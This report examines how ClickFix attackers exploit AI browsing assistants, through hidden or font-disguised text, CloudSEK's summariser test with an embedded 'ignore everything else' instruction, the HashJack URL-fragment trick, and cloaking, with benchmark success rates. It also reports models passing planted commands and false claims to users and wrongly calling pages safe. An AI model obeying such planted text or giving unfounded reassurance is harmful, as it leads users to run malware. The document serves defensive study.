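The agents did worse when the text looked normal. In one contract, Tritium disguised only the fact that the confidentiality terms also covered "successors and assigns". Some platforms, particularly cheaper ones, gave the wrong answer about the Word version. In another contract, the page showed "Maryland" but the underlying text was "Delaware". Every platform reported that Delaware law governed the Word version, and most made the same mistake with the PDF. Tritium doesn't say how many platforms it tested.

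LayerX's page falls somewhere between these cases. It contained a conspicuous block of gibberish, which a capable agent might decode or look at in a screenshot. But it also contained plenty of readable fan fiction, which gave an assistant little reason to do either. A current agent with tools and time might well catch the trick, but an assistant answering quickly in a chat panel, with only the page's text, seems much less likely to.

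### Why visitors had to type the command

When someone copies text from a web page, the browser normally copies the underlying characters, not the shapes on the screen. In the toy example, a user who copied "tea" would paste "qmx". Proofpoint's researchers noticed this on the fake bank page, where readable text became scrambled when they pasted it into a file. Tritium saw the same with its disguised contracts, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports it for PDFs with altered fonts.

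This is a problem for ClickFix attackers, who usually rely on victims pasting commands. A visitor who copied the commands from LayerX's page into a terminal would have pasted gibberish and most likely seen an error message. The page therefore asked visitors to type the commands.

A command that visitors must type has to be short, because they need to get every space and symbol right. Many ClickFix commands are long and deliberately scrambled, and hardly anyone would type one out. Typing also takes longer than pasting and makes visitors look at each character, which gives them more time to reconsider. A short command can still be enough, as LayerX's two lines show, but fewer people will probably run it than if they could paste it.

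An attacker could save the user from typing the command by adding a "copy" button that puts the real command on the clipboard. The button needs a script, which LayerX's version didn't, and a security scanner might find the command there. Ordinary ClickFix pages can already keep the command in a script, so the font would do little more to hide it. The font could still disguise the instructions around the command, such as a request to open a terminal and paste, which an assistant might otherwise flag as suspicious.

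Malwarebytes recommends that users who want to check a command copy the exact command into the AI instead of relying on its reading of the web page. This works well when the page has put the command on the clipboard, because the assistant then receives what the terminal would have received. It works less well when the user selects the text on a page like LayerX's, because the assistant gets gibberish and can't tell what the real command would do.

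The gibberish is a useful warning. Han found that ordinary websites sometimes disguise figures with a font, perhaps to stop other people's programs from collecting them, but a site that honestly wants visitors to run a command has no reason to make the command impossible to copy. If the text changes when the user pastes it, it is sensible to leave the page.

A user who still wants to know what the command does can type it into the chat by hand or give the assistant a screenshot. A screenshot also shows the instructions around the command, so the assistant can judge the page's explanation for the command as well.

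Even when the user can copy the command, the pasted text may differ from what the page displays. Tritium's "Maryland" contract suggests that a page could display a dangerous command but produce a harmless one when the user copies it. An assistant would then be correct to call the pasted command safe, but the user might go back to the page and type the dangerous one. The user could catch the difference by comparing the pasted text with the screen, character by character. LayerX's page didn't use this trick.

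## Hidden instructions that the assistant repeats to the user

LayerX's page showed the user a command that the assistant couldn't read. An attacker can also put the command where the assistant will read it but the user won't see it.

The attacker adds a block of text to an ordinary article, giving the ClickFix steps: which window to open, what to paste and when to press Enter. Style rules make the block invisible to a visitor, who then asks a browsing assistant to summarize the page. Many assistants work from extracted text, and simple extraction discards the style rules, so the model receives the hidden block as if it were any other paragraph.

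The model may treat the hidden block as part of the article. A summary that mentions the steps is then accurate in a sense, because the steps are in the text the model received. The model may instead treat the block as an instruction about how to answer, which is indirect prompt injection. In both cases, the attacker's steps appear in the assistant's panel in its usual helpful tone, and the user can't tell which happened.

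Hiding the instructions also leaves less for anyone to notice. A fake CAPTCHA has to display instructions to do something strange, and a colleague looking at the same screen might object. With hidden instructions, a user who goes back to check the page will find only the article.

### CloudSEK's summariser test

In August 2025, CloudSEK, a Singapore security company, built a page to test whether an AI summariser would repeat hidden instructions to the user. Its visible text was about neuromuscular signalling and immune feedback. The page also contained dozens of copies of a set of ClickFix steps in transparent or zero-size text. A separate hidden block, also repeated, contained instructions for the summariser to ignore everything else and reproduce the steps word for word.

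CloudSEK gave the page to Sider.ai, a commercial AI tool that summarises web pages. The summary included instructions to open the Windows Run box and run a PowerShell command. The command was harmless, but few users could have worked that out by reading it because it was encoded.

Most of the summaries contained only the steps, but some also described the article. In one that CloudSEK quotes, the steps for resolving "the issue" are followed by a sentence saying that the document also mentions neuromuscular research. CloudSEK treats these mixed answers as a weakness and expects better wording to bring the success rate close to 100%. But mixed answers may not be worse for an attacker, because a summary that describes the real article may be more believable than one that ignores it. A bigger problem with both kinds of summary is that a person reading about the immune system has no issue to resolve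 and might wonder why the assistant is mentioning the Run box.

CloudSEK then repeated the test with its own summarising extension and got the same result. It concluded that any summariser that takes in raw HTML is vulnerable. Tests of two tools, one of them built by CloudSEK, are weak evidence for that. iTnews' *AI summarisers open to 'ClickFix' social engineering attacks* says the attack worked on multiple commercial tools, but Sider.ai is the only commercial product CloudSEK shows a result for. CloudSEK doesn't give the number of runs, the share of mixed answers or the model behind either tool.

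The paper acknowledges several limits. Models answer differently from one run to the next, the test covered only a few tools, and the attack works only if nothing removes the hidden text before the model reads the page. The test also had no human subjects, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have followed the summary.

### Why repetition and a steering instruction can take over a summary

A summariser has to work out what a page is mainly about, and the space the page gives to a topic is normally a good clue. If most of the extracted text is instructions for running a command, a model that relies on this clue will include the command in its summary.

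A request such as "Summarise this page" also leaves the format and emphasis unspecified, so a hidden instruction can supply them without openly contradicting the user. A narrower question, such as what the article says about one protein, would probably leave fewer details for the attacker to fill in.

CloudSEK calls the repetition "prompt overdose" and says it pushes the real article out of the model's context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. This is probably not the main reason it works, because fifty copies of an 80-word block come to a little over 5,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the HTML that GPT-5.1 received at an average step in the WorkArena tests. The mixed answers also described the article, so the model had evidently received it. Repetition could still push the article out if a tool cuts long pages short, because the tool might keep the attacker's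 text at the top and drop the article below it.

CloudSEK didn't test the repetition and the steering instruction separately, so its results don't show which of them did more.

### Fonts that hide the text from the person

*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, the 2025 paper on malicious fonts, varied the amount of repetition. Its fonts display harmless words at a normal size and colour, while the underlying character codes spell out the attacker's prompt. A filter that looks for tiny or transparent text would miss this prompt.

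The researchers planted prompts in web pages and PDFs, had AI models read them, and checked whether the hidden message reached the user. The message promoted either a company's slogan or a political view. These were the success rates:

| Document | Company slogan | Political view |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 46.67% | 20.00% |
| PDF | 70.00% | 63.33% |

The paper suggests that HTML markup interfered with the prompt on web pages. In its tests, a single copy of the prompt worked 10% of the time, and adding more copies raised this to as much as 50%. A slogan prompt worked 40% of the time at the top of a document, 30% in the middle and 20% at the bottom. The round numbers suggest only about ten trials per setting, so the general trend is more reliable than any single figure.

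Repetition doesn't always help. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted fake pages in search results and asked AI agents to recommend a product or service. With Gemini 3 Flash, returning up to three copies of the same fake source made little difference, but adding different sources that agreed raised the success rate from 39% with one source to 77% with three. Repetition may therefore affect a summary by changing what most of the text is about, but have much less effect when a model is weighing evidence.

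The font tests covered six models, all now old. GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable, at 76.67% for slogans and 80% for political views, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet had lower rates. The paper takes this as a sign that better language skills make a model easier to attack, but the models came from two companies that train them differently, which could explain the gap just as well.

A slogan is also much easier to get into an answer than a terminal command, because a model has little reason to refuse it. In the paper's other experiment, hidden prompts asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could send email from the user's account, to send the attacker details from the user's chat. With a blunt instruction, the model sent people's names in 50% of 60 tests but never sent a social security or credit card number. When the researchers disguised the instruction as a routine request from the user,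 it sent social security numbers in 20% of tests and card numbers in 30%. A model that repeats a slogan might likewise refuse to pass on a suspicious command, unless the attacker makes the request look innocent.

### HashJack

The attacker doesn't always need to control the page. A web address can end in a fragment, the part after a "#" sign, which browsers normally use to jump to a section of the page. The browser doesn't send the fragment to the website. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the network security company Cato Networks, showed that an attacker could use the fragment to give instructions to a browsing assistant.

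The attacker adds "#" and an instruction to the end of a genuine page's address and shares the link by email or on social media. The page loads as usual. When the user asks the assistant a question, the browser passes the full address to the model along with the page, and the model may follow the instruction after the "#". This part of the address, called the fragment, doesn't appear in the website's logs or in the network traffic that company filters inspect. The user could see it in the address bar, but few people read a long address to the end, and the attacker can also disguise the wording.

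Simonovich's example instructions are only a sentence or two long, so CloudSEK may not have needed the dozens of copies it used, at least for some assistants.

Simonovich tested six scenarios on demonstration sites, including false medical doses and fake support numbers. The closest to ClickFix is "malware guidance", in which the user asks how to install something. In one example, the assistant tells the user to install another package first and links to malware. In another, it tells the owner of a smart doorbell to open a network port and add an SSH key, a credential that would let the attacker log in to the device remotely. This pretext is much more plausible than CloudSEK's, because someone who asks how to install a product expects technical steps.

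Comet, Copilot for Edge and Gemini for Chrome all passed the attacker's guidance on to the user, but they handled links differently. Comet displayed direct links. Edge asked for confirmation when the user clicked one. Chrome often turned links into Google searches, which made the malware harder to reach directly.

The confirmation box and the rewritten links would do little against ClickFix. They apply only to links, and a terminal command is plain text that the user copies out of the answer. Simonovich's published examples don't include a ClickFix command, so some of the assistants might have refused to repeat one.

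HashJack didn't work on Claude for Chrome or OpenAI's Atlas. In Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*, Simonovich explained that Claude for Chrome has no direct access to the URL fragment. The attack's failure therefore doesn't show that Claude would have recognised the trick. Simonovich didn't explain why the attack failed on Atlas.

The versions that failed date from summer 2025. Microsoft and Perplexity released fixes before Simonovich published in November, while Google considered the behaviour intended. Simonovich's report doesn't include the number of attempts at each scenario. Simonovich thinks widespread abuse is unlikely because the victim has to open the link and then ask the assistant something.

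### How often current assistants follow planted text

Most of the models in these 2025 tests are now out of date. More recent measurements suggest that leading models usually ignore fixed planted text, but that attackers who keep rewriting it can still succeed.

The test most like CloudSEK's used instructions from real websites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional sources, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. About 87% were invisible to users. Many were nuisances more than attacks. The most common type told AI models to return random numbers. Others came from site owners who didn't want AI systems to use their content.

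The researchers then gave 100 of these pages to 13 models and asked for summaries. They presented each page in four forms:

| What the model received | Followed the planted instruction |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% |
| HTML | 1.1% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% |
| Full server response | 0.2% |

Plain text, which some makers use to save money, was the riskiest format because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden. HTML shows when a sentence sits inside a comment or has a style rule that makes it invisible. Small models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, and the larger and commercial ones followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. The figures for HTML and full responses are low partly because about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the full-response runs ended in errors, mostly from pages that were too long for the model. The snapshot had few such errors,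 so it is better evidence that page structure reduces the risk.

Anthropic's published figures for its own browser agents also suggest progress. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. VentureBeat later reported a rate of 31% for Opus 4.8 before safeguards, but this may not be comparable with the 8.0% for Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios are typical, the true rate could be nearly 3%. Other companies' assistants are harder to compare. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from the first half of 2026, OpenAI had tested prompt injection only through connectors, which link its models to other services, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3.

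Real attackers can rewrite their text until it works. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The team, from Perplexity and two universities, collected planted instructions that a browser agent had encountered in real use between September 2025 and September 2026, then tested them on seven models in 1,024 tasks. When an instruction failed, another AI studied why and rewrote the instruction, for up to 64 attempts in all. The table separates attacks that only had to change the assistant's answer from attacks that had to make it take an action, such as altering a file or sending a message.

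| Model | Original text, all goals | After rewriting, answer only | After rewriting, action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% |

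The "answer only" column matters most here, because a ClickFix attacker only needs the assistant to repeat the instructions to the user, who then runs the command. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were much better at refusing harmful actions than at keeping planted material out of their answers. GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate with the original text, but the attack succeeded in most tasks after the text was rewritten. A good score against fixed text is therefore weak evidence of how a model will fare against a persistent attacker.

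These figures come from a benchmark that includes only instructions that also appear in a screenshot of the page, so it mostly tests text a user could have seen and doesn't directly test hidden text. That may make little difference to a model that receives plain text. The attacks also had many aims, and getting an assistant to pass on a terminal command might be harder than getting it to insert a false claim.

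Models that could recognise an attack sometimes still followed it. When the researchers separately asked the models to check pages for attacks, the models flagged 74% of the cases in which they had followed the planted instruction during a task. These cases include partial compliance, such as adopting a tone the instruction asked for.

Differences in the effort put into attacks explain much of the variation in other published success rates. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried 140 hand-written, multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a browser, and none worked. Saban argues that the high rates in other papers come largely from machine-optimised wording and models no longer in use. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts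 to attack 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. These rates are lower than those in *BrowseSafe++*, but the two are not directly comparable because the competition counted individual attempts, whereas *BrowseSafe++* counted a task as lost if any of 64 attempts worked. An attacker who can practise on the assistant the victim uses needs only one version that works, though it may stop working when the maker updates the model.

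The newest models are still vulnerable. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark with an attacker that adapts to its target, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely engaged with pop-ups and similar tricks, but what the paper calls direct prompt injection still succeeded against both about a third of the time. Progress has also been uneven between models. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%, but the small GPT-5 Nano in only 8.4%.

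A website could also recognise an AI visitor and send it a different page, so the planted text wouldn't need to be hidden. The user wouldn't find that text even by searching the page source in their own browser. This seems to be rare so far. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compared what 4,705 popular sites sent to AI agents and to ordinary browsers. Only four sent the agents text addressed to AI that the browser didn't receive. One was a major news publisher, which added a bank's sponsored copy.

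Openly published instructions were more common. About 70 sites had a public file with instructions for AI models on how to describe the site or which of its products to recommend. In tests on open models, these instructions changed the answers even when the models were warned that the content was untrusted.

Planted text may also work better when it makes false claims than when it gives instructions. In the search tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues, hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time on average across 13 models. Hidden false factual claims succeeded 2.4% of the time, and 18.2% with Gemini 3 Flash. Models have learned to treat instructions on a web page as suspect, but a false claim looks like the information they were searching for. Visible fake pages were far more effective than either kind of hidden text, with an average success rate of 37.2% when several cited one another.

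The same researchers ran one of the few tests in which the attacker's goal was to get a command into the answer. They asked for help finding a skill, an add-on for an AI agent, and planted three fake sources all recommending one that didn't exist. In ten scenarios involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill every time and gave the exact command for installing it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it, but it also failed to give a useful answer in all ten scenarios when the search results were genuine. In eight of those, it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill for it existed.

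## Why an incomplete reading produces the answer "safe"

An assistant can give false reassurance when it finds nothing dangerous in the text it received and tells the user that the page is safe. It may be right about the text, but it can conclude that the page is safe only if the text would have included anything dangerous on the page.

A user who asks whether a page is safe wants an answer about the whole page, and the assistant can easily give one after reading only the extracted text. That text also tends to look complete, because if the extraction leaves out a picture or a pop-up, the remaining sentences still read as a coherent article. Even a visible gap may not prevent the mistake, since the assistants in LayerX's test called a page safe although it contained a block of gibberish.

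Models also tend to pass on what their tools give them. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search tool and rewrote the relevant part of the results. When the false answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one, the models repeated it 68% of the time on average. They repeated it 56% of the time even on questions they could answer correctly without searching. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 took a shorter version of the test and repeated the false answer about half the time. Some models questioned the result or stated the right answer in their reasoning, but still gave the user the false answer, rarely with a warning.

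Those models had some knowledge to check the results against, but an assistant reading an unfamiliar web page usually has nothing to compare the text with, so it has even less reason to doubt what it reads.

A model that lacks evidence can admit this, however. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, gave four models a vague alert about a web server under attack, along with a summary of the network records. Each model had to answer "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain". The researchers then let the models search the detailed logs and answer again. They ran each version 100 times per model:

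| Model | "Benign" from the summary | "Uncertain" from the summary | "Malicious" after searching the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 99% | 94% |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 0% | 81% |

No model recognised the attack from the summary, but only Gemma always called it benign. The prompt probably helped the others avoid this, because it allowed the answer "uncertain" and reserved "malicious" and "benign" for confident verdicts. A person asking about a web page is unlikely to add such an instruction, though the assistant's maker could. GPT-5-mini was also too cautious with records of harmless traffic, answering "uncertain" all 100 times even after searching the logs. The study covered one attack and small models that are now old, so it shows that a model can withhold a verdict but not how often today's assistants do.

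### How a reading falls short

A long page may exceed the limit on how much text the assistant can read. When rhyannonjoy set a limit of 5,000 tokens on Anthropic's web fetch tool, the menus and links at the top of the page used it all up. The text stopped in the middle of a web address, before the page's tutorial began. A malicious command near the bottom of a long page would be cut off in the same way. In a newer version of the tool, Claude can write code that filters a page before reading it, which could also remove a command.

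Text inside images is often missing too. The fetch tool accepts only text and PDF files, so a command shown in an image on a web page wouldn't be in the text it returns.

Some content doesn't exist until the visitor clicks. A fake CAPTCHA may show only a checkbox at first, then reveal the instructions for pasting a command once the visitor ticks it. An assistant that read the page before the click would find an ordinary-looking CAPTCHA, and a screenshot taken then would show the same thing.

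An assistant could read every word on the screen and still not know what a script has put on the clipboard. But it would see a request to open a terminal and paste something, which is reason enough for a warning.

A custom font can show the user instructions where the assistant reads gibberish, and a server can send the assistant a different page from the one the user has open.

Some of these gaps leave traces in the text, such as gibberish or a sentence that breaks off, but an image or an unopened pop-up may leave none. A model also can't reliably tell how much it has read. In rhyannonjoy's tests, Claude estimated one page's length at 13,700 characters in one run and 14,200 in another, but a script measured 25,925. The software that fetches the page can more easily detect whether it cut anything. Anthropic's guide lists the address, the content and the time of retrieval among the things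 each result includes, but doesn't list a notice that the tool has shortened the text.

### Pages that change for AI visitors

A server can recognise many AI visitors by the name their software sends. Chen and colleagues compared what popular sites send to AI agents and to browsers, and measured how much this name affects the result. Their program requested each page as Chrome, then under a series of other names, then as Chrome again, all within a minute or two. Pages also change as adverts and headlines rotate, so the researchers used the repeated Chrome visits to work out how much change was normal and counted only what went beyond it.

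When the program called itself ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's page fetcher uses, it received the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites. Another 21% refused it, and 5% sent an altered page. Many of the altered pages had little to do with AI, since an invented research bot also received altered pages on 2.9% of sites. The refusals were partly a response to impersonation. Anthropic's real fetcher, which connects from addresses the company publishes, loaded 77% of the 180 pages that were blocked for a program that only claimed its name.

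A refusal is the less dangerous failure for someone checking a page, because the assistant receives an error or a block page and can tell the user. An altered page looks normal to the assistant. The researchers had six open models answer questions from both versions of a page, and a different model judged whether the user would come away with materially different information. Depending on the model, shortened pages changed the answer 61 to 78 percentage points more often than a repeat visit with an ordinary browser did, and replaced pages 31 to 60 points more often. Refused pages changed it 83 to 100 points more often, but telling the user that the page couldn't be opened would presumably count as a changed answer.

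Only four sites had text that was written for AI systems and withheld from browsers. An automatic search for phrases aimed at AI found matches on 77 sites, 76 of which sent the same text to ordinary browsers.

These figures describe ordinary websites, mainly popular ones sampled during one week of October 2026, and the comparison would miss a change made only to an image. The low rate is weak evidence about malicious pages, because someone running a ClickFix page has a much stronger motive than a shop or a newspaper to show the assistant a harmless version. An assistant that reads the tab the user already has open avoids this problem, because it doesn't request the page again.

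### Answers from a version the user did not see

Liu and Ming tested misleading PDFs and counted a trick as successful only when the model presented the attacker's version as part of the document, not when it warned about hidden text. The successful tricks are therefore direct evidence that models answer from text the user did not see.

Liu and Ming describe two conditions that extracted text should meet. Soundness means that the text contains no important claim that is missing from the visible page or contradicts it. Completeness means that the text leaves out nothing that would change the answer. Hidden instructions violate soundness. Concealing a command or cutting a long page short violates completeness.

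Their tests mostly measured violations of soundness, so they are only indirect evidence about what a model does when a command is missing from the text.

Software can misread a page even when all the text is visible. In one trick, people read a table row by row, but the file stores it column by column, so software that follows the stored order can attach a value to the wrong label. A small hidden change can also get through where a large one doesn't. The service for the Kimi K2.6 model mostly dropped hidden paragraphs from its summaries, but it often kept a few hidden characters added to the end of a visible code. In a terminal command, a few characters can make a harmless line destructive.

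Liu and Ming also tested 16 programs that extract text from PDFs, and each returned text that differed from the visible page for at least nine of the 25 tricks. Switching products didn't reliably help. Four more tricks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its web chat than through Anthropic's developer interface, while two fewer worked on GPT-5.4 in its web chat than through OpenAI's. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models on one's own computer, also passed the misleading text to the model, for 16 and 17 of the tricks respectively.

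### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to show what the answer "safe" is worth when some attacks are concealed. Suppose users ask an assistant about 100 pages. Seventy are harmless, 20 are malicious with a command the assistant can read, and 10 are malicious with the command concealed from it. The assistant judges what it reads fairly well:

| Type of page | Pages | Flagged | Called safe |
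|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Malicious, command readable | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Malicious, command concealed | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All pages | 100 | 25 | 75 |

Of the 75 pages the assistant calls safe, 12 (16%) are malicious, compared with 30% of all pages. A "safe" answer therefore lowers the risk, but all of the reduction comes from readable attacks, which make up 20% of all pages and less than 3% of those called safe.

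Concealed attacks make up 10% of all the pages but 13.3% of those the assistant called safe. Their share is larger among the safe pages because the assistant flagged 25 pages, none of which were concealed attacks.

An answer is evidence against an attack only if the assistant gives it less often when there is an attack than when there isn't. This assistant says "safe" for all of the concealed attacks and 90% of the harmless pages. A "safe" answer therefore multiplies the odds that a page is a concealed attack rather than harmless by 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, raising them from 10:70 to 10:63. This increase is tiny, but a user worried about this kind of attack would expect a large decrease.

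Improving the assistant's judgment wouldn't help much. Even if it flagged all 20 readable attacks and no harmless pages, it would call 80 pages safe, and 10 of them, or 12.5%, would be malicious. If it instead kept its original error rates but could read every command, it would catch 27 of the 30 attacks and call 66 pages safe, of which 3, or 4.5%, would be malicious.

Attackers could also respond to a good assistant by concealing more commands. If they concealed the commands on all 30 malicious pages, the assistant would call 93 pages safe, and 32% of those would be malicious, slightly more than the share among all the pages.

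Nobody knows the real proportions. If malicious pages were much rarer, all of these percentages would be smaller. Concealed attacks would still make up a larger share of the pages the assistant called "safe" than of all the pages it checked, as long as it never flagged concealed attacks and sometimes flagged other pages.

### Three questions behind "Is this safe?"

People who ask whether a page is safe may be asking about the site, the text on the page or the command, and the answer can differ for each. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes a 2025 campaign in which a Google advert led to a shared conversation on the real ChatGPT website. The conversation posed as an installation guide for the Atlas browser, but its command installed the AMOS infostealer. On LayerX's page, the assistants received harmless text while the user saw a harmful command.

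A calibrated answer is no more confident than its evidence allows. For each question, it might look something like this:

| Question | What the assistant needs | A calibrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this site reputable? | The exact address and the site's record | "This is a well-known company's real site, but anyone can publish a shared chat on it. The address doesn't tell you whether this guide is safe." |
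| Is this page's text harmless? | The whole page, as the user sees it | "I found nothing harmful in the text I received. I haven't seen the images, or anything the page has put on your clipboard." |
| Is this exact command harmless? | The command and anything it downloads | "This downloads a program from an address I don't recognise and runs it. I can't see the program, so I wouldn't run this." |

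A favorable answer about the site or the text shouldn't make the user much more confident in the command. If the page asks visitors to run a command that the assistant hasn't seen, the assistant could say that it can't judge the command and ask the user to paste it into the chat, but not into a terminal.

LayerX similarly recommends that an assistant avoid strong claims such as "The page is safe" if it can't render the page, check its fonts and compare the two versions. This is sensible and takes much less work than reading every page twice, but the assistant needs a record of which checks it skipped. Claude estimated the length of a page badly, so the fetching software should probably supply that record.

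Calibration also means giving fewer answers. Suppose the assistant in the invented example declined to give a verdict whenever it knew its reading was incomplete, and that this covered all 10 concealed attacks and 30 of the 63 harmless pages it used to call safe. It would then call 35 pages safe, of which 2, or about 6%, would be malicious. But users would hear "I can't tell" about 40 pages, three-quarters of them harmless, and some would probably stop asking.

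Instructions may make models more careful. Yang and colleagues found that models told to verify their tools' results repeated false ones less often, with little loss of accuracy when the results were correct. They tested factual errors, so it isn't clear that the same wording would help with missing text.

### How well models judge a command they can read

Asking the user to paste the command helps only if the model can judge it, and nobody seems to have published a large test of today's leading assistants on real ClickFix commands. Kaspersky suggests pasting an unfamiliar command into an AI chat and asking whether it is dangerous, and says ChatGPT "typically handles this task fairly well". It gives one encouraging example, in which ChatGPT warned against following the fake Atlas guide, but the command was fairly obviously malicious.

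*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 549 Linux commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. An open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, received one command at a time. In one set-up it caught 63% of the dangerous commands and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones. In the other it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 11%.

Models built to filter unsafe content did no better overall. IBM's Granite Guardian caught 82% of the dangerous commands but also flagged 46% of the safe ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught only 30% of the dangerous commands and flagged 2% of the safe ones. The researchers' checker, which relies mainly on fixed rules and uses a model only for borderline commands, caught 76% of the dangerous commands and flagged fewer than 1% of the safe ones.

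These results probably understate how well a leading assistant can judge a ClickFix command. The main model was small by current standards and was given no conversation for context. Some of the labels also depend on context. One command labelled dangerous deletes a computer's log files, which an intruder might do to hide an attack or an administrator to free up space. A ClickFix command that downloads a program from a strange address and immediately runs it is usually less ambiguous.

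But many legitimate installation commands also download and run a program. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) reports that models often classified a script as malware when it downloaded a safe program, because they based the classification on the download and not its context. Programmers who get such warnings about software they trust may learn to dismiss them.

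Even a model with mediocre accuracy can be useful if it receives the command. Suppose all 100 pages in the invented example contained a command, and users pasted each one exactly into the chat. At the better of Qwen's two sets of error rates, the model would flag about 20 of the 30 malicious commands and 8 of the 70 harmless ones. It would call the other 72 safe, and about 14% of those would be malicious. That is slightly better than the 16% from the assistant that caught nine out of ten readable attacks but couldn't read the rest. The attacks that had been concealed from that assistant make up 10% of all the pages but would make up only about 4.5% of those called safe, so a "safe" answer would now be evidence against such an attack.

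An assistant can read an entire command and still not see the malicious code. The command in the fake Atlas guide only downloaded a script, which then downloaded the malware. An assistant could fetch the script and read it, but the attacker's server could send the assistant a harmless script and the user's computer a malicious one.

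## Trust in assistants and the real attacks that have used it

An assistant that calls a malicious command safe does harm only if the user then runs the command. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether people will run a malicious command after an assistant has approved it. The nearest evidence comes from tests of how people respond to other kinds of bad security advice from AI.

### Following advice without trusting it

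*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes a deception experiment with 15 people who thought they were testing a new cybersecurity chatbot. Each participant played a new employee setting up a work laptop, and could consult the chatbot while configuring a working copy of Windows. All knew Windows, but none worked in security.

The researchers had trained two versions of Llama 3.2, a small open model. The good chatbot answered questions during the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a bad one, which gave harmful advice and invented reasons for it, such as that modern practice no longer requires long passwords. The order of the tasks varied, so the bad chatbot covered each topic for some participants. After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions were. The researchers sorted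 these ratings into trust and distrust, using comments and actions to decide the middling scores:

| Task | The bad chatbot's advice | Trusted it | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Firewall | Open two network ports to incoming traffic | 3 | 3 |
| Antivirus | Run several antivirus programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
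| Screen lock | Turn it off, or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

Eight participants followed all of the bad advice they received, four followed some of it and three followed none. The paper reports that participants completed 16 of the 30 bad-advice tasks as the chatbot advised. The participant figures imply 20, perhaps because the paper's count excludes tasks that participants reported as unfinished.

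Many people who followed the advice doubted it. Participants distrusted the bad chatbot in 17 of the 28 ratings. One, who knew nothing about configuring firewalls, followed the instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness". Another said they wouldn't trust a chatbot to help an average person secure a computer, but had opened the ports anyway. Nobody reported suspecting deception in the study.

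Participants were best at rejecting advice when they could picture what might go wrong, such as after leaving a screen unlocked. They were more easily fooled by the antivirus advice, because two layers of protection sound better than one. Few people can picture what a terminal command will do, so a request to run one is probably more like the firewall task.

Trust also rose when the chatbot gave correct directions to a setting, even if its advice about what to do there was bad. One participant's trust rating went up after the chatbot told them to disable the screen lock, apparently because it had described the right menu. This effect would help a ClickFix attacker, whose directions for opening a terminal and pasting a command are usually accurate.

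The sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would follow all the bad advice runs from about 30% to 75%. Participants knew the researchers were watching, had no internet access, and were told to base their decisions on the chatbot's advice, all of which probably made them more compliant. Nobody received the same bad advice from a printed manual or a colleague, so the study can't show how much it mattered that the source was an AI. The advice was also about settings, and participants might have been more alarmed by a request to paste a line of text they couldn't read.

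A larger set of experiments suggests that people are slow to notice when an assistant is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with an advisor. In the main conditions, the advisor was an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

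An infostealer can finish its work without any visible sign, and the TerminalFix command even printed a message that the check had succeeded. Someone who runs a malicious command could therefore believe that the assistant gave good advice.

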